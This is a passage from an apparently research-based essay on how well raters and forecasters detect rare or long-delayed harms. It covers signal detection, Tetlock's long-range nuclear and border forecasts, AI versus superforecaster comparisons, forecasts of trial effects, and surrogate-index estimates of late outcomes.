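| 50% | Equal | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Equal | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 times as bad | 2 | 74% | 9% |

The judge is equally perceptive in all three rows. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and harms occur in 1% of cases, an ideal judge will miss 90% of them. Missing that many is a mistake only if a miss is worse than a false alarm, as it is with cancers and weapons. Missing a slight harm to one user may not be worse, so a rater who lets most such harms pass may be using a sensible criterion for single cases. But the same harm repeated across many users could justify a much lower criterion.

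Other experiments have found that people can become more willing to see something as a threat when threats become rare. David Levari and colleagues reported in 2018 that people asked to pick out blue dots from a series of blue and purple ones began to call some purple dots blue once blue dots became rare, an effect known as prevalence-induced concept change. The effect also appeared in judgments more closely related to harm. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject innocuous ones. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to be consistent prevented it.

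In signal detection terms, people in Wolfe's experiments raised their criterion as targets became rare, while people in Levari's lowered it. The two groups of researchers studied the contradiction together and reported in 2021 that feedback accounts for much of it. When people learned after each answer whether they had been right, rare targets made them more reluctant to say yes, presumably because they found out that yes was usually wrong. Without feedback, they could only compare each case with the others, and after a long run of purple dots, a bluish purple one looks blue. Cox was still investigating the role of feedback in 2026.

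The type of task probably also matters. The people in Levari's experiments looked directly at each dot, face or proposal and only had to classify it, so they couldn't miss one by ending a search too early. A rater who reads two short answers about headphones is in a similar position. A reviewer who has to find one bad step among hundreds in an agent's trajectory is more likely to stop searching too soon.

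Levari's results may seem to fit judges of distant harms better, because these judges rarely find out what happened. If so, raters would begin to flag milder faults as chatbots improve and dangerous answers become rare. This could help them catch small harms. A line about treats that looks innocent after a morning of reading instructions for fraud might stand out in a batch where everything else is harmless. But raters would probably flag more harmless lines too.

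Raters may, however, get another kind of feedback if their employer compares their verdicts with those of colleagues or with an answer key. Suppose the friendlier answer does lead to a few late fees, but the answer key lists it as harmless because whoever wrote the key didn't foresee them. A rater who flags the answer is told they were wrong, and then needs more evidence before flagging similar cases, where a lower criterion would have caught the harm. This change depends on how many cases the rater sees and what they are told about them, not on how far away the fees are, so it could happen within a single day's work.

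Employers can also reduce misses by planting cases they know to be harmful and telling judges afterwards whether they caught them. In a laboratory search for rare letters, planting targets and giving feedback on them made people miss fewer of the targets that weren't planted. But when people searched for two different letters, detection improved more for the letter that researchers planted more often. Planted cases would therefore help reviewers mainly with kinds of harm that somebody had already thought of.

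## The accuracy of long-range forecasts of world events

A judge who notices that an action might do harm still has to predict whether it will. Researchers have tested this ability mostly with state forecasts, which are predictions of how the world will be, such as whether a country will have nuclear weapons in 25 years. Judging an action also requires an impact forecast, a prediction of the difference the action will make. But someone who can't foresee the state of the world at all is unlikely to foresee how one action will change it.

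### How researchers score forecasts

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Suppose somebody had said in 1997 that North Korea had a 70% chance of testing a nuclear weapon within ten years. North Korea tested one in 2006, so the forecast would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If North Korea had not tested one by the deadline, the forecast would have scored 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

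An average Brier score means little without a comparison, because some questions are easier than others. If 10% of the events in a set happen, always forecasting 0% scores 0.10, and always forecasting 10% (the base rate) scores 0.09. A forecaster who scores 0.08 on this set did far better than someone who always forecasts 50%, but only slightly better than those two strategies, neither of which requires any knowledge of the individual cases.

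Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events they rate at 20% will occur. Always quoting the base rate gives good calibration without any ability to tell one case from another. Researchers therefore also measure resolution, which is higher when the events a forecaster rates as likely happen much more often than those they rate as unlikely. The Brier score combines the two:

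Brier score = calibration error + p(1 − p) − resolution

Here p is the base rate, and p(1 − p) is the score for always quoting it.

The Brier score is a poor test of forecasts about small risks. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0% will on average score only 0.0001 worse than one who says 1%. The logarithmic score is harsher. It is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score.

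### Nuclear weapons and borders from 1988 to 2022

Few studies have scored forecasts made decades ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 about events up to 25 years away, and the last of the 25-year questions could be scored in 2022. The results appear in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

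In both 1988 and 1997, participants assessed 21 candidates for nuclear weapons, nearly all of them countries. They gave the probability that each would officially declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a border would change. The researchers chose cases in which a change was conceivable, so they left out countries like Iceland. Four of the participants in 1988 and 11 in 1997 were experts on nuclear weapons, and nine in 1997 were experts on borders and secession. The rest were well-educated generalists. Most people finished the nuclear questions in about an hour.

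The table compares their average Brier scores with two simple rules.

| Forecast | Share of cases that changed | Always answer zero | Always quote that share | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
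| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three periods, the average error on nuclear weapons was 0.034 for nuclear experts and 0.057 for non-experts. On borders, it was 0.097 for experts and 0.092 for non-experts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Error grew about 2.5 times faster with time on borders than on nuclear weapons. Both groups still beat the base-rate rule on borders at 25 years, even though the rule had the unfair advantage of using frequencies that nobody could have known in 1997.

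The nuclear experts did better mainly because they were better at distinguishing countries where changes would happen from those where they wouldn't. Their calibration was similar to the non-experts', but their resolution was twice as high (0.046 against 0.023). At 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. The experts therefore had more hits without more false alarms, as judges with higher sensitivity should.

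This advantage depends on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Because Tetlock asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years, they account for four of the five positive outcomes among the 42 nuclear questions at 25 years. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy in both subjects and helped most at 25 years.

The study also illustrates how an improbable event can reverse a ranking of forecasters. In 1997, nuclear experts put the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and non-experts at 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had begun by 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 on their 10- and 25-year forecasts and the non-experts 0.73, where lower is better. The scores reflect only one course of events,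 so they can't establish which group estimated the risk better.

### A scale too coarse for small risks

Participants had to answer in steps of 0.1. Some complained that they couldn't express low probabilities, and the researchers told them to round anything below 0.05 to zero. As a result, 65% of the judgments were zero.

An answer of zero could therefore mean that an event was impossible or that it had a 4% chance. Rounding 4% down to zero hardly affects a Brier score, but a judge of small harms needs to distinguish the two, because small risks add up over many people. The study provides good evidence that some people can pick out the countries most likely to change over 25 years, but no evidence about whether they can tell a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 1,000.

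Tetlock and colleagues recommend that future studies first ask forecasters how likely an event is ever to happen, and then ask for the dates by which it would be 25%, 50% or 75% likely to have happened, assuming it happens at all. This would let forecasters express very low probabilities, but checking those probabilities would still take many questions. By the sample-size formula used earlier for late fees, researchers would need roughly 1,050 questions rated at 1% and another 1,050 rated at 0.1% for a good chance of confirming that the first kind of event happens more often. Tetlock's study had 42 nuclear questions and 40 about borders, each with three deadlines.

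### How small risks accumulate

A risk that is negligible in any one year can become large over a long period. If an event has the same probability f in each year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

| Risk per year | Over 5 years | Over 25 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
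| 2% | 9.6% | 40% | 87% |

A forecaster in Tetlock's study who estimated a constant risk of 1% a year would have had to answer 0 for the five-year forecast, because the cumulative risk of 4.9% is closer to 0 than to 0.1. The same forecaster should have answered 0.2 for the 25-year forecast.

People can overestimate or underestimate cumulative risk. If the yearly risk is 1%, adding it up over a century gives 100%, which is too high, while an estimate of 1% for the whole century is far too low. Tetlock and colleagues describe underestimation as a well-replicated finding. They suggest that people judge how dangerous a country or situation is, turn that impression into a probability for the first period, and then adjust it too little for longer periods.

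The participants allowed for time to some extent. Their average forecast rose by 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years, and by another 8 between 10 and 25 years. If the risk is constant, someone who gives 10% for five years should give 19% for ten years and 41% for 25. This formula predicted the later forecasts better than simple addition did, but most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than it implied. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula.

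Forecasts lower than the formula's aren't necessarily mistakes, because the formula assumes a constant risk and the real risk may change. Tetlock and colleagues consider this explanation but reject it for the years 1997 to 2022. The border results give a reason to take it more seriously. Four of the 40 cases changed within five years. If every case had kept the same risk, about 16 would have changed within 25 years, but only nine did.

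Differences between cases can produce this pattern even if the risk in each case stays constant, just as uncertainty about a yearly risk can justify a discount rate that falls with time. If half the borders have no chance of changing and the other half each have a 20% chance of changing in any five-year period, on average 10% will change in the first five years, but only 34% within 25 years. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of border they have should therefore raise their probability more slowly over longer periods than the formula implies. Forecasters whose probabilities fell below the formula's may have been anchored to their first answer, as Tetlock and colleagues think, or may have been allowing for this uncertainty.

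### Older forecasts and shorter horizons

Many people have published forecasts for decades ahead, but few are useful for measuring accuracy. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed them in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and found that many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others were precise, such as a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (the actual figure was about 370). Even precise forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There was also usually no simple forecasting rule to compare them with, and forecasters had little incentive to be accurate because nobody planned to check.

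Muehlhauser also examined a common claim about Tetlock's earlier work, that experts' accuracy falls towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Accuracy did fall, but by less than he had expected from the claim.

The Good Judgment Project, a later tournament led by Tetlock and others, gives more detail on forecasts up to about a year ahead. It identified a group of unusually accurate participants, called superforecasters. Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports, showing how well people separated events that happened from events that didn't. Roughly 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did about as well as chance. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

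Extending that flat stretch to ten years would be risky, because most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. Questions that ask whether something will happen by a deadline also get easier as the deadline approaches, partly because most of the period is already over. A forecaster who considers in November whether a treaty will be signed this year already knows what happened in the first ten months. Accuracy therefore declines at longer horizons both because seeing further ahead is harder and because forecasters lose this advantage.

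Social scientists have done less well than superforecasters, at least when forecasting gradual changes in society. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, gave 86 teams 39 months of American data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. The teams then forecast up to 12 of these measures for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. On average, they were no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. They beat all three of the study's simple statistical rules on only one of the 12 measures. In a second tournament six months later, 120 teams received more recent data and beat all three rules on five measures.

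The pandemic made this an unusual year to forecast, but it affected the statistical rules too. Teams did better when they had expertise in the particular subject, used simpler models and relied on past data. Experts do not necessarily predict slow change more accurately than a rule that extrapolates from past data.

### What a short-term record reveals about long-term forecasts

Waiting 25 years to score a forecast is impractical, so it would be useful if people who forecast the next few years well also forecast the distant future well. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested part of this idea. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential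 risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the results.

Participants badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
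| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results reflect one trend, so a single wrong belief about the speed of AI development could explain them all. Participants made the opposite error about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A prediction of harm from a new technology could therefore be wrong because the technology arrives much sooner or much later than expected.

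Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

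Short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently rate the dangers by 2100 higher or lower than the least accurate quarter did, so people can't settle the disagreement by siding with the better forecasters. Short-term skill may still be useful over longer periods, but nobody yet knows whose long-term estimates are right. Similarly, Tetlock's nuclear experts had been more accurate than non-experts up to 2022, but their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use within a century was 40%, nearly the same as the non-experts' 42%.

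### Statistical models at 10 and 25 years

Economic records go back far enough to test long-range forecasts without waiting decades for the outcomes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) tests six statistical models on measures such as economic growth, inflation and interest rates. An earlier version describes 136 data series, each covering roughly 150 years. Starting with 48 years of data, a model forecast the average value over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. Lunsford and West then moved the starting point forward a year and repeated the exercise.

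Each forecast was a range that should contain the true average 68% of the time. For measures that tend to return to a typical level, such as economic growth, one of the better models predicted each year's value from the year before. Its ranges contained the true average 61% to 80% of the time in half of the sets of forecasts at 10 years, and 53% to 78% of the time in half of the sets at 25 years. For measures that drift, such as interest rates, a model that expected no change from the latest value worked reasonably well over the same periods. No model was well calibrated at 50 years.

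Simple models can therefore produce well-calibrated forecasts for at least 25 years ahead. Unlike a person judging a possible harm, they had long records of the same quantity and a target that averaged out the ups and downs of individual years. A well-calibrated forecast can also be imprecise. A range of 1% to 3% for average growth may be perfectly calibrated, but it is too wide to reveal the effect of a policy that lowers growth by 0.05 percentage points.

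### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, combines questions about published data with questions from prediction websites. On the questions from prediction websites, the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median.

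The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best Brier score for a language model improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in about a year, and that superforecasters were still 0.017 points ahead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes ForecastBench's comparison of AI systems with superforecasters in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. Some AI systems may also be copying prediction markets. One model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, warns that systems tested on past events may have had access to information from after the forecast date.

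Metaculus, a forecasting website, has professional forecasters and AI systems predict the same future events, which avoids the outdated comparison and the problem of later information. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professionals led the best AI systems by an average of 20 points per question. By spring 2026, Metaculus found a lead of only 1.25 points on 99 shared questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points for the summer. Neither of the 2026 leads was statistically significant, although people still took the top four individual places in the summer.

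People can also use AI while forecasting. Good Judgment always keeps people involved in its work for clients. It says that AI models have not matched its superforecasters in that work, but it describes the sample as small and gives no figures. This evidence is too limited to show whether people and AI together forecast better than either alone.

Results on short-range questions don't establish how well AI systems would forecast events decades away. Researchers can't test this by giving current models the questions that Tetlock asked in 1997, because the models' training data include the outcomes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, and argues that researchers now need to learn how its accuracy declines on other kinds. These include conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event would be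 if another happened.

### The sceptical and the moderate readings

Tetlock and colleagues contrast two positions on long-range forecasting. Radical sceptics hold that the world is too sensitive to small accidents for anyone to foresee events decades ahead. More moderate "meliorists" expect some subjects to be predictable and others not.

Sceptics can point out that the study's questions were easy. The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, and the period was fairly calm. Anyone who followed the news could have ruled out Sweden or Brazil as a future nuclear power. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, where there was less settled science to draw on. A sceptic could then treat the nuclear result as a lucky match between experts' beliefs and later events.

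Moderates can partly answer this, because the nuclear experts still beat the generalists both when the analysis counted only the three countries that newly acquired the bomb as hard cases and when it added countries that had seemed close to building one, such as Iran. The experts may have succeeded because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering and usually takes years of visible preparation, while a border can change after a sudden political collapse. On this evidence, the extreme claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead is probably wrong, but skill at forecasting one subject is a poor guide to skill at forecasting another.

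The moderate case becomes much weaker beyond 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the growth in error and extrapolated them. The curves suggest that nuclear experts would still beat someone who always answers 50% after a century, while forecasters of borders would lose that advantage just after 50 years. But this comparison is undemanding, because always answering zero also beats always answering 50% as long as fewer than a quarter of the events happen.

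## Forecasts of what a particular action will cause years later

A forecaster can correctly predict that a border will change without knowing whether any particular action will contribute to the change. To forecast an action's impact, people have to compare the future in which somebody takes the action with the future in which nobody does, and only one of those futures will happen.

A judge can be good at state forecasts and bad at impact forecasts, or the reverse. Suppose again that 1% of users will fall behind on their payments after reading the plainer headphones answer, and 1.1% after reading the friendlier one. A judge who forecasts 1% for both is almost exactly right about each future but misses the harm. If the judge instead forecasts 2% and 2.1%, both forecasts are badly wrong, but the difference between them is exactly right. Impact forecasts can even be easier than state forecasts,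 because the judge can ignore anything that would affect both futures equally, such as a recession. But most actions make only a small difference to outcomes that have many other causes, so a slight error about either future can hide that difference.

Impact forecasts are also harder to check, because nobody can observe what the same user would have done after reading the other answer. Researchers instead compare groups of people in randomised trials, like those of rofecoxib, and call the difference between the groups' average outcomes the treatment effect. They often express it in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ, to compare effects on incomes, test scores and health. An effect of 0.1 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics* notes that researchers have followed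 relatively few trials over the long run, although several studies estimate large benefits.

### Forecasts of seven long trials

Testing a ten-year forecast normally takes ten years. The researcher David Rhys Bernard avoided most of the wait by choosing trials that had started years earlier but whose late results were not yet public. *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal on the website Manifund, describes the plan. Forecasters could see only early results, typically from about two years after a trial started. A forecast of a ten-year result therefore extended about eight years beyond the evidence, but Bernard could soon score it.

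*Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (Bernard et al., 2024) reports on 25,980 forecasts from 511 people, who predicted the short-run and long-run effects of seven trials lasting at least five years. The participants were academics, lay people, and experienced forecasters with good records on forecasting websites. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than lay people, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks.

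Participants gave a range of possible effects as well as a central estimate. In a progress report on Manifund, Bernard explains that experienced forecasters beat academics on a logarithmic score, which takes the whole range into account. The two groups did about equally well when scored only on how far their central estimates were from the results. The experienced forecasters were apparently better at judging how uncertain an effect was, but not at predicting the most likely effect.

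All three groups were still overconfident, which is a particular problem for detecting small harms because it can lead a judge to almost rule them out. Suppose a judge expects a programme to raise incomes by 0.10 SD and is 80% sure that the effect will be between 0.05 and 0.15 SD. If the judge's uncertainty follows a bell curve, this range implies only a 0.5% chance that the programme lowers incomes. If a well-calibrated range around the same best guess would have been −0.05 to 0.25 SD, the chance is about 20%.

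Bernard and co-authors also gave randomly chosen participants forecasting advice, details about the programme, or information about the place where it ran. They found no evidence that any of this improved accuracy. A short briefing may therefore do little to help raters predict late fees. It could still help them notice that fees are possible, but the study could not test this because the researchers told participants which outcomes to predict.

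### Optimism about what programmes achieve

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but they had some ability to tell more effective treatments from less effective ones. The average forecast for a project was quite a good guide to its actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field didn't help, and people who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate.

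Forecasters sometimes remain too optimistic even after seeing evidence of failure. Ahrenshop and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, asked 280 academics and policy researchers to forecast the effects of a programme in Pakistan. Members of a provincial assembly had recorded phone messages for their constituents. Some messages included a question that people could answer by pressing a key. The programme had no detectable effect on what constituents thought of their representative or the government, or on whether they expected to hold their representative to account. The average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects.

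An earlier pilot with 1,200 households had also found no effect, and Ahrenshop and colleagues eventually told all participants this and let them revise their forecasts. Only participants who did not claim expertise in the subject revised them as the researchers had expected. On average, participants also greatly underestimated how many households would pick up when called and greatly overestimated how many of those would answer a question. They expected just over half in each case.

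A single trial that found no effect can't establish a general bias, because any forecaster who thinks a programme has some chance of working will predict an average effect above zero. DellaVigna and Vivalt's larger collection is better evidence. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) found the same bias in five studies with 640 behavioural scientists, who overestimated both how well interventions work and how strongly phenomena such as temporal discounting affect behaviour. Their predictions were no more accurate than simple rules, one of which was to assume that interventions have no effect.

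Forecasters who do worse than a rule that always predicts zero effect may still be useful for detecting harm, because that rule never identifies a harmful programme. Calling every chatbot answer harmless has the same flaw.

Optimism can hide a small harm when a judge adds a fixed amount to every effect, but not when a judge multiplies every effect. Suppose a programme reduces people's savings by 0.05 SD. A judge who adds 0.10 SD to every effect will predict a gain of 0.05 SD and miss the harm, while a judge who doubles every effect will predict a loss of 0.10 SD, which exaggerates the harm but detects it. DellaVigna and Vivalt propose shrinking forecasts to make them more accurate. Moving a forecast towards zero would correct the judge who doubles effects, but it would never turn the other judge's predicted gain into a loss.

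These studies provide little evidence about which form is more common, because researchers seldom run trials of programmes they expect to do harm. If forecasters are optimistic about benefits because they think programme designers are competent, they will probably underestimate side effects too, but if they expect everything to have a large effect, they may overestimate harms. Only a set of trials in which many treatments did harm could settle this.

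### Choosing between two actions

A judge who overestimates the effects of two actions by the same amount can still tell which is better. Otis tested this kind of judgment with 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts, covering seven large trials in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. The treatments included psychotherapy and training, and the outcomes included employment and vaccination. When two policies aimed at the same outcome, 65% of individual experts correctly identified the one with the larger effect, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

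The average forecast of 30 experts picked the better policy 86% of the time, and averaging just ten experts' forecasts raised the success rate by 18 percentage points. With 30 experts, the rate rose to 92% when Otis counted only pairs of policies whose measured effects differed more clearly, so some of the apparent mistakes were probably due to chance differences in the trials.

Averaging removes errors only if they differ between people. If each of 30 experts had a 65% chance of being right about each pair, independently of the others, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. The crowds did worse, probably because most experts made the same mistake on some pairs. Most forecasters were also too optimistic about the Pakistani phone messages, so averaging 280 forecasts did not remove the error.

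Blind spots shared by all the raters matter more for late harms than for the effects a trial sets out to measure. If five raters each have a rough idea of how many users will pay late fees, the average of their estimates could be more accurate than most of the individual estimates. But if none of them thinks of late fees, averaging their verdicts on the headphones answers will only make the company more confident in the friendlier one.

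In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) found similar benefits from averaging when 208 experts predicted how 15 incentives would affect people's effort on a task. The average forecast beat 96% of the individual ones. Experts with more citations, higher academic rank or relevant experience were no more accurate. The effects were immediate, so the experiment did not test forecasts for later years.

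### AI forecasts of trial results

AI models now predict the results of economic trials better than simple rules do. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models the plans that researchers had registered before their studies, and scored the predictions against results that became public after each model's training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 predictions about 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 SD. Always predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 SD.

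GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, about half the 0.040 from always predicting no effect. The AI forecasts were also fairly well calibrated, with the models' 80% ranges containing the result about 80% of the time. The people in Bernard's study were overconfident, but the two studies used different trials, so their results don't allow a direct comparison of people with AI.

AI forecasts were more accurate for studies with longer plans, while extra information did not help Bernard's participants. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Bernard assigned the information at random, whereas studies with longer plans may differ in other ways that make their results easier to predict.

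An error of 0.05 SD is small for someone choosing between a useful programme and a useless one, but it is more than twice the size of a slight harm such as a 0.02 SD fall in people's savings. Vivalt's sample also contained relatively few results in the harmful direction, and the models predicted few. The sample is therefore much better evidence that AI can estimate the size of benefits than that it can identify the occasional programme that causes harm.

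### Estimating a late effect from early ones

Researchers can estimate an action's long-term effects without asking anyone for a forecast, by measuring what happens soon after the action and using a statistical model to predict the rest. Doctors have long done this with a single early outcome, such as using tumour size after surgery to estimate how long patients will live. In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many early outcomes into one prediction, called a surrogate index.

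Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, explain the method with a programme that gives cash to the parents of eight-year-olds. Researchers want to know whether the children will finish high school at 18, but they have data only up to age ten. They also need records of other children whom somebody followed from ten to 18. The calculation has three steps:

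1. In the older records, the researchers model how outcomes at age ten, such as school enrolment and test scores, predict graduation.
2. They use the model to predict each trial child's chance of graduating from that child's outcomes at age ten.
3. They compare the average prediction for children whose parents received cash with the average for the others.

If Y is the late outcome and S stands for the early ones, the index is the average value of Y among people in the older records with the same S:

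h(s) = E[Y | S = s]

The estimated long-run effect is the average of h in the treated group minus its average in the control group.

Suppose 60% of the children in the older records who were enrolled at ten later graduated, compared with 10% of those who weren't. If the cash raises enrolment at ten from 80% to 90%, the predicted graduation rate rises from 50% to 55%. The researchers would estimate a benefit of 5 percentage points eight years before they could measure graduation rates.

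The estimate is correct only under three assumptions. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Early outcomes must predict late ones in the same way in the trial as in the older records. Once the researchers know the early outcomes, knowing who received the treatment must not improve their predictions of the late outcome. This third condition, called surrogacy, is the hardest to satisfy because the early measurements must capture every way the treatment affects the late outcome.

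Surrogacy also fails if something the researchers haven't measured affects both early and late outcomes. Children with supportive parents may be more likely both to be in school at ten and to graduate. The model would then attribute the parents' influence to enrolment and overestimate the benefit of getting another child enrolled. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes a related problem with records of people who went on to receive more treatments. The model attributes the effects of those later treatments to the early outcomes, and so overestimates the effect of a single new treatment.

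### The surrogate index in nine long trials

Bernard and colleagues tested the method on nine trials that had already measured outcomes five to 20 years after treatment. The trials covered cash transfers and grants in several countries, psychotherapy in Pakistan, deworming in Kenya and other programmes meant to help people. For each trial, the researchers calculated the real long-run effect, hid the late outcomes, and estimated the effect again from earlier surveys.

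The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD on average, whichever statistical model the researchers used. They think the main reasons are missing early measurements and errors in the model that predicts late outcomes. The index also gave more precise estimates than the actual late outcomes did, because it leaves out much of the random variation in people's later lives. Its standard errors were on average 52% as large. Matching that precision using the actual late outcomes would require nearly four times as many participants.

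Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This is sensible for a beneficial programme, but whether it is safe for a harmful one depends on the cause of the bias, which might shift every estimate downwards or pull every estimate towards zero. As an invented example, the shift could be 0.05 SD, or the pull could halve each effect.

| True long-run effect (SD) | Estimate if the index shifts effects down | Estimate if the index pulls effects towards zero |
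|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

A downward shift and a pull towards zero give the same estimate for the beneficial programme, so trials of successful programmes can't easily distinguish them. The index would exaggerate harms and make harmless programmes look harmful if the pattern is a downward shift, but a pull towards zero would make harms look smaller than they are and the supposed lower bound too optimistic. In an online discussion of *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, a co-author wrote that the team couldn't be sure which pattern was right, but that its proposed explanation was compatible with a pull towards zero.

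The nine trials were also inconclusive about whether the bias grows with the delay, but random error does seem to grow. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard corrected the same kind of predictions for bias and found that the remaining error increased gradually and roughly linearly over horizons of one to 20 years. These were statistical predictions, so the error in human judgments might grow faster or more slowly.

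The noisier a prediction is, the less it should change a judge's mind. If a judge starts with the belief that effects are zero on average, and both the true effects and the prediction's errors follow bell curves, the best estimate is

prediction × v ÷ (v + e)

where v is the variance of true effects (the square of their standard deviation) and e is the variance of the prediction's error. Suppose true effects typically vary by 0.1 SD and a model predicts a harm of 0.05 SD. If the prediction's error also has a standard deviation of 0.1, the judge should expect a harm of 0.025 SD and put the chance that the action is harmful at about 64%. If the error is twice as large, the expected harm falls to 0.01 SD and the chance to about 54%, barely more than a coin toss.

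Bernard also extended the trend over centuries, but those estimates are very fragile. The post gives both 561 and 1,600 years as the time after which a predicted effect should keep only a tenth of its size.

### When early outcomes hide a late harm

A surrogate index can make a harmful programme look beneficial if it omits the way the harm occurs. In the cash-transfer example, suppose some parents use the money to start a business, and their children leave school at 15 to work in it. If this lowers graduation by 7 percentage points while better early enrolment raises it by 5, the programme reduces graduation by 2 points overall. At age ten the researchers would see only the rise in enrolment and predict a 5-point gain, and a larger trial would make them more confident in that prediction without correcting it.

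New kinds of harm are especially hard to detect this way, because the older records must contain enough examples for the model to learn from. Clear-cell cancer was almost unknown in young women before DES, so no records from the early 1950s could have shown which features of a newborn predicted it. The method would have worked only partly at best for rofecoxib, because an index based on blood pressure, which researchers can measure early, would have missed any harm the drug did through clotting.

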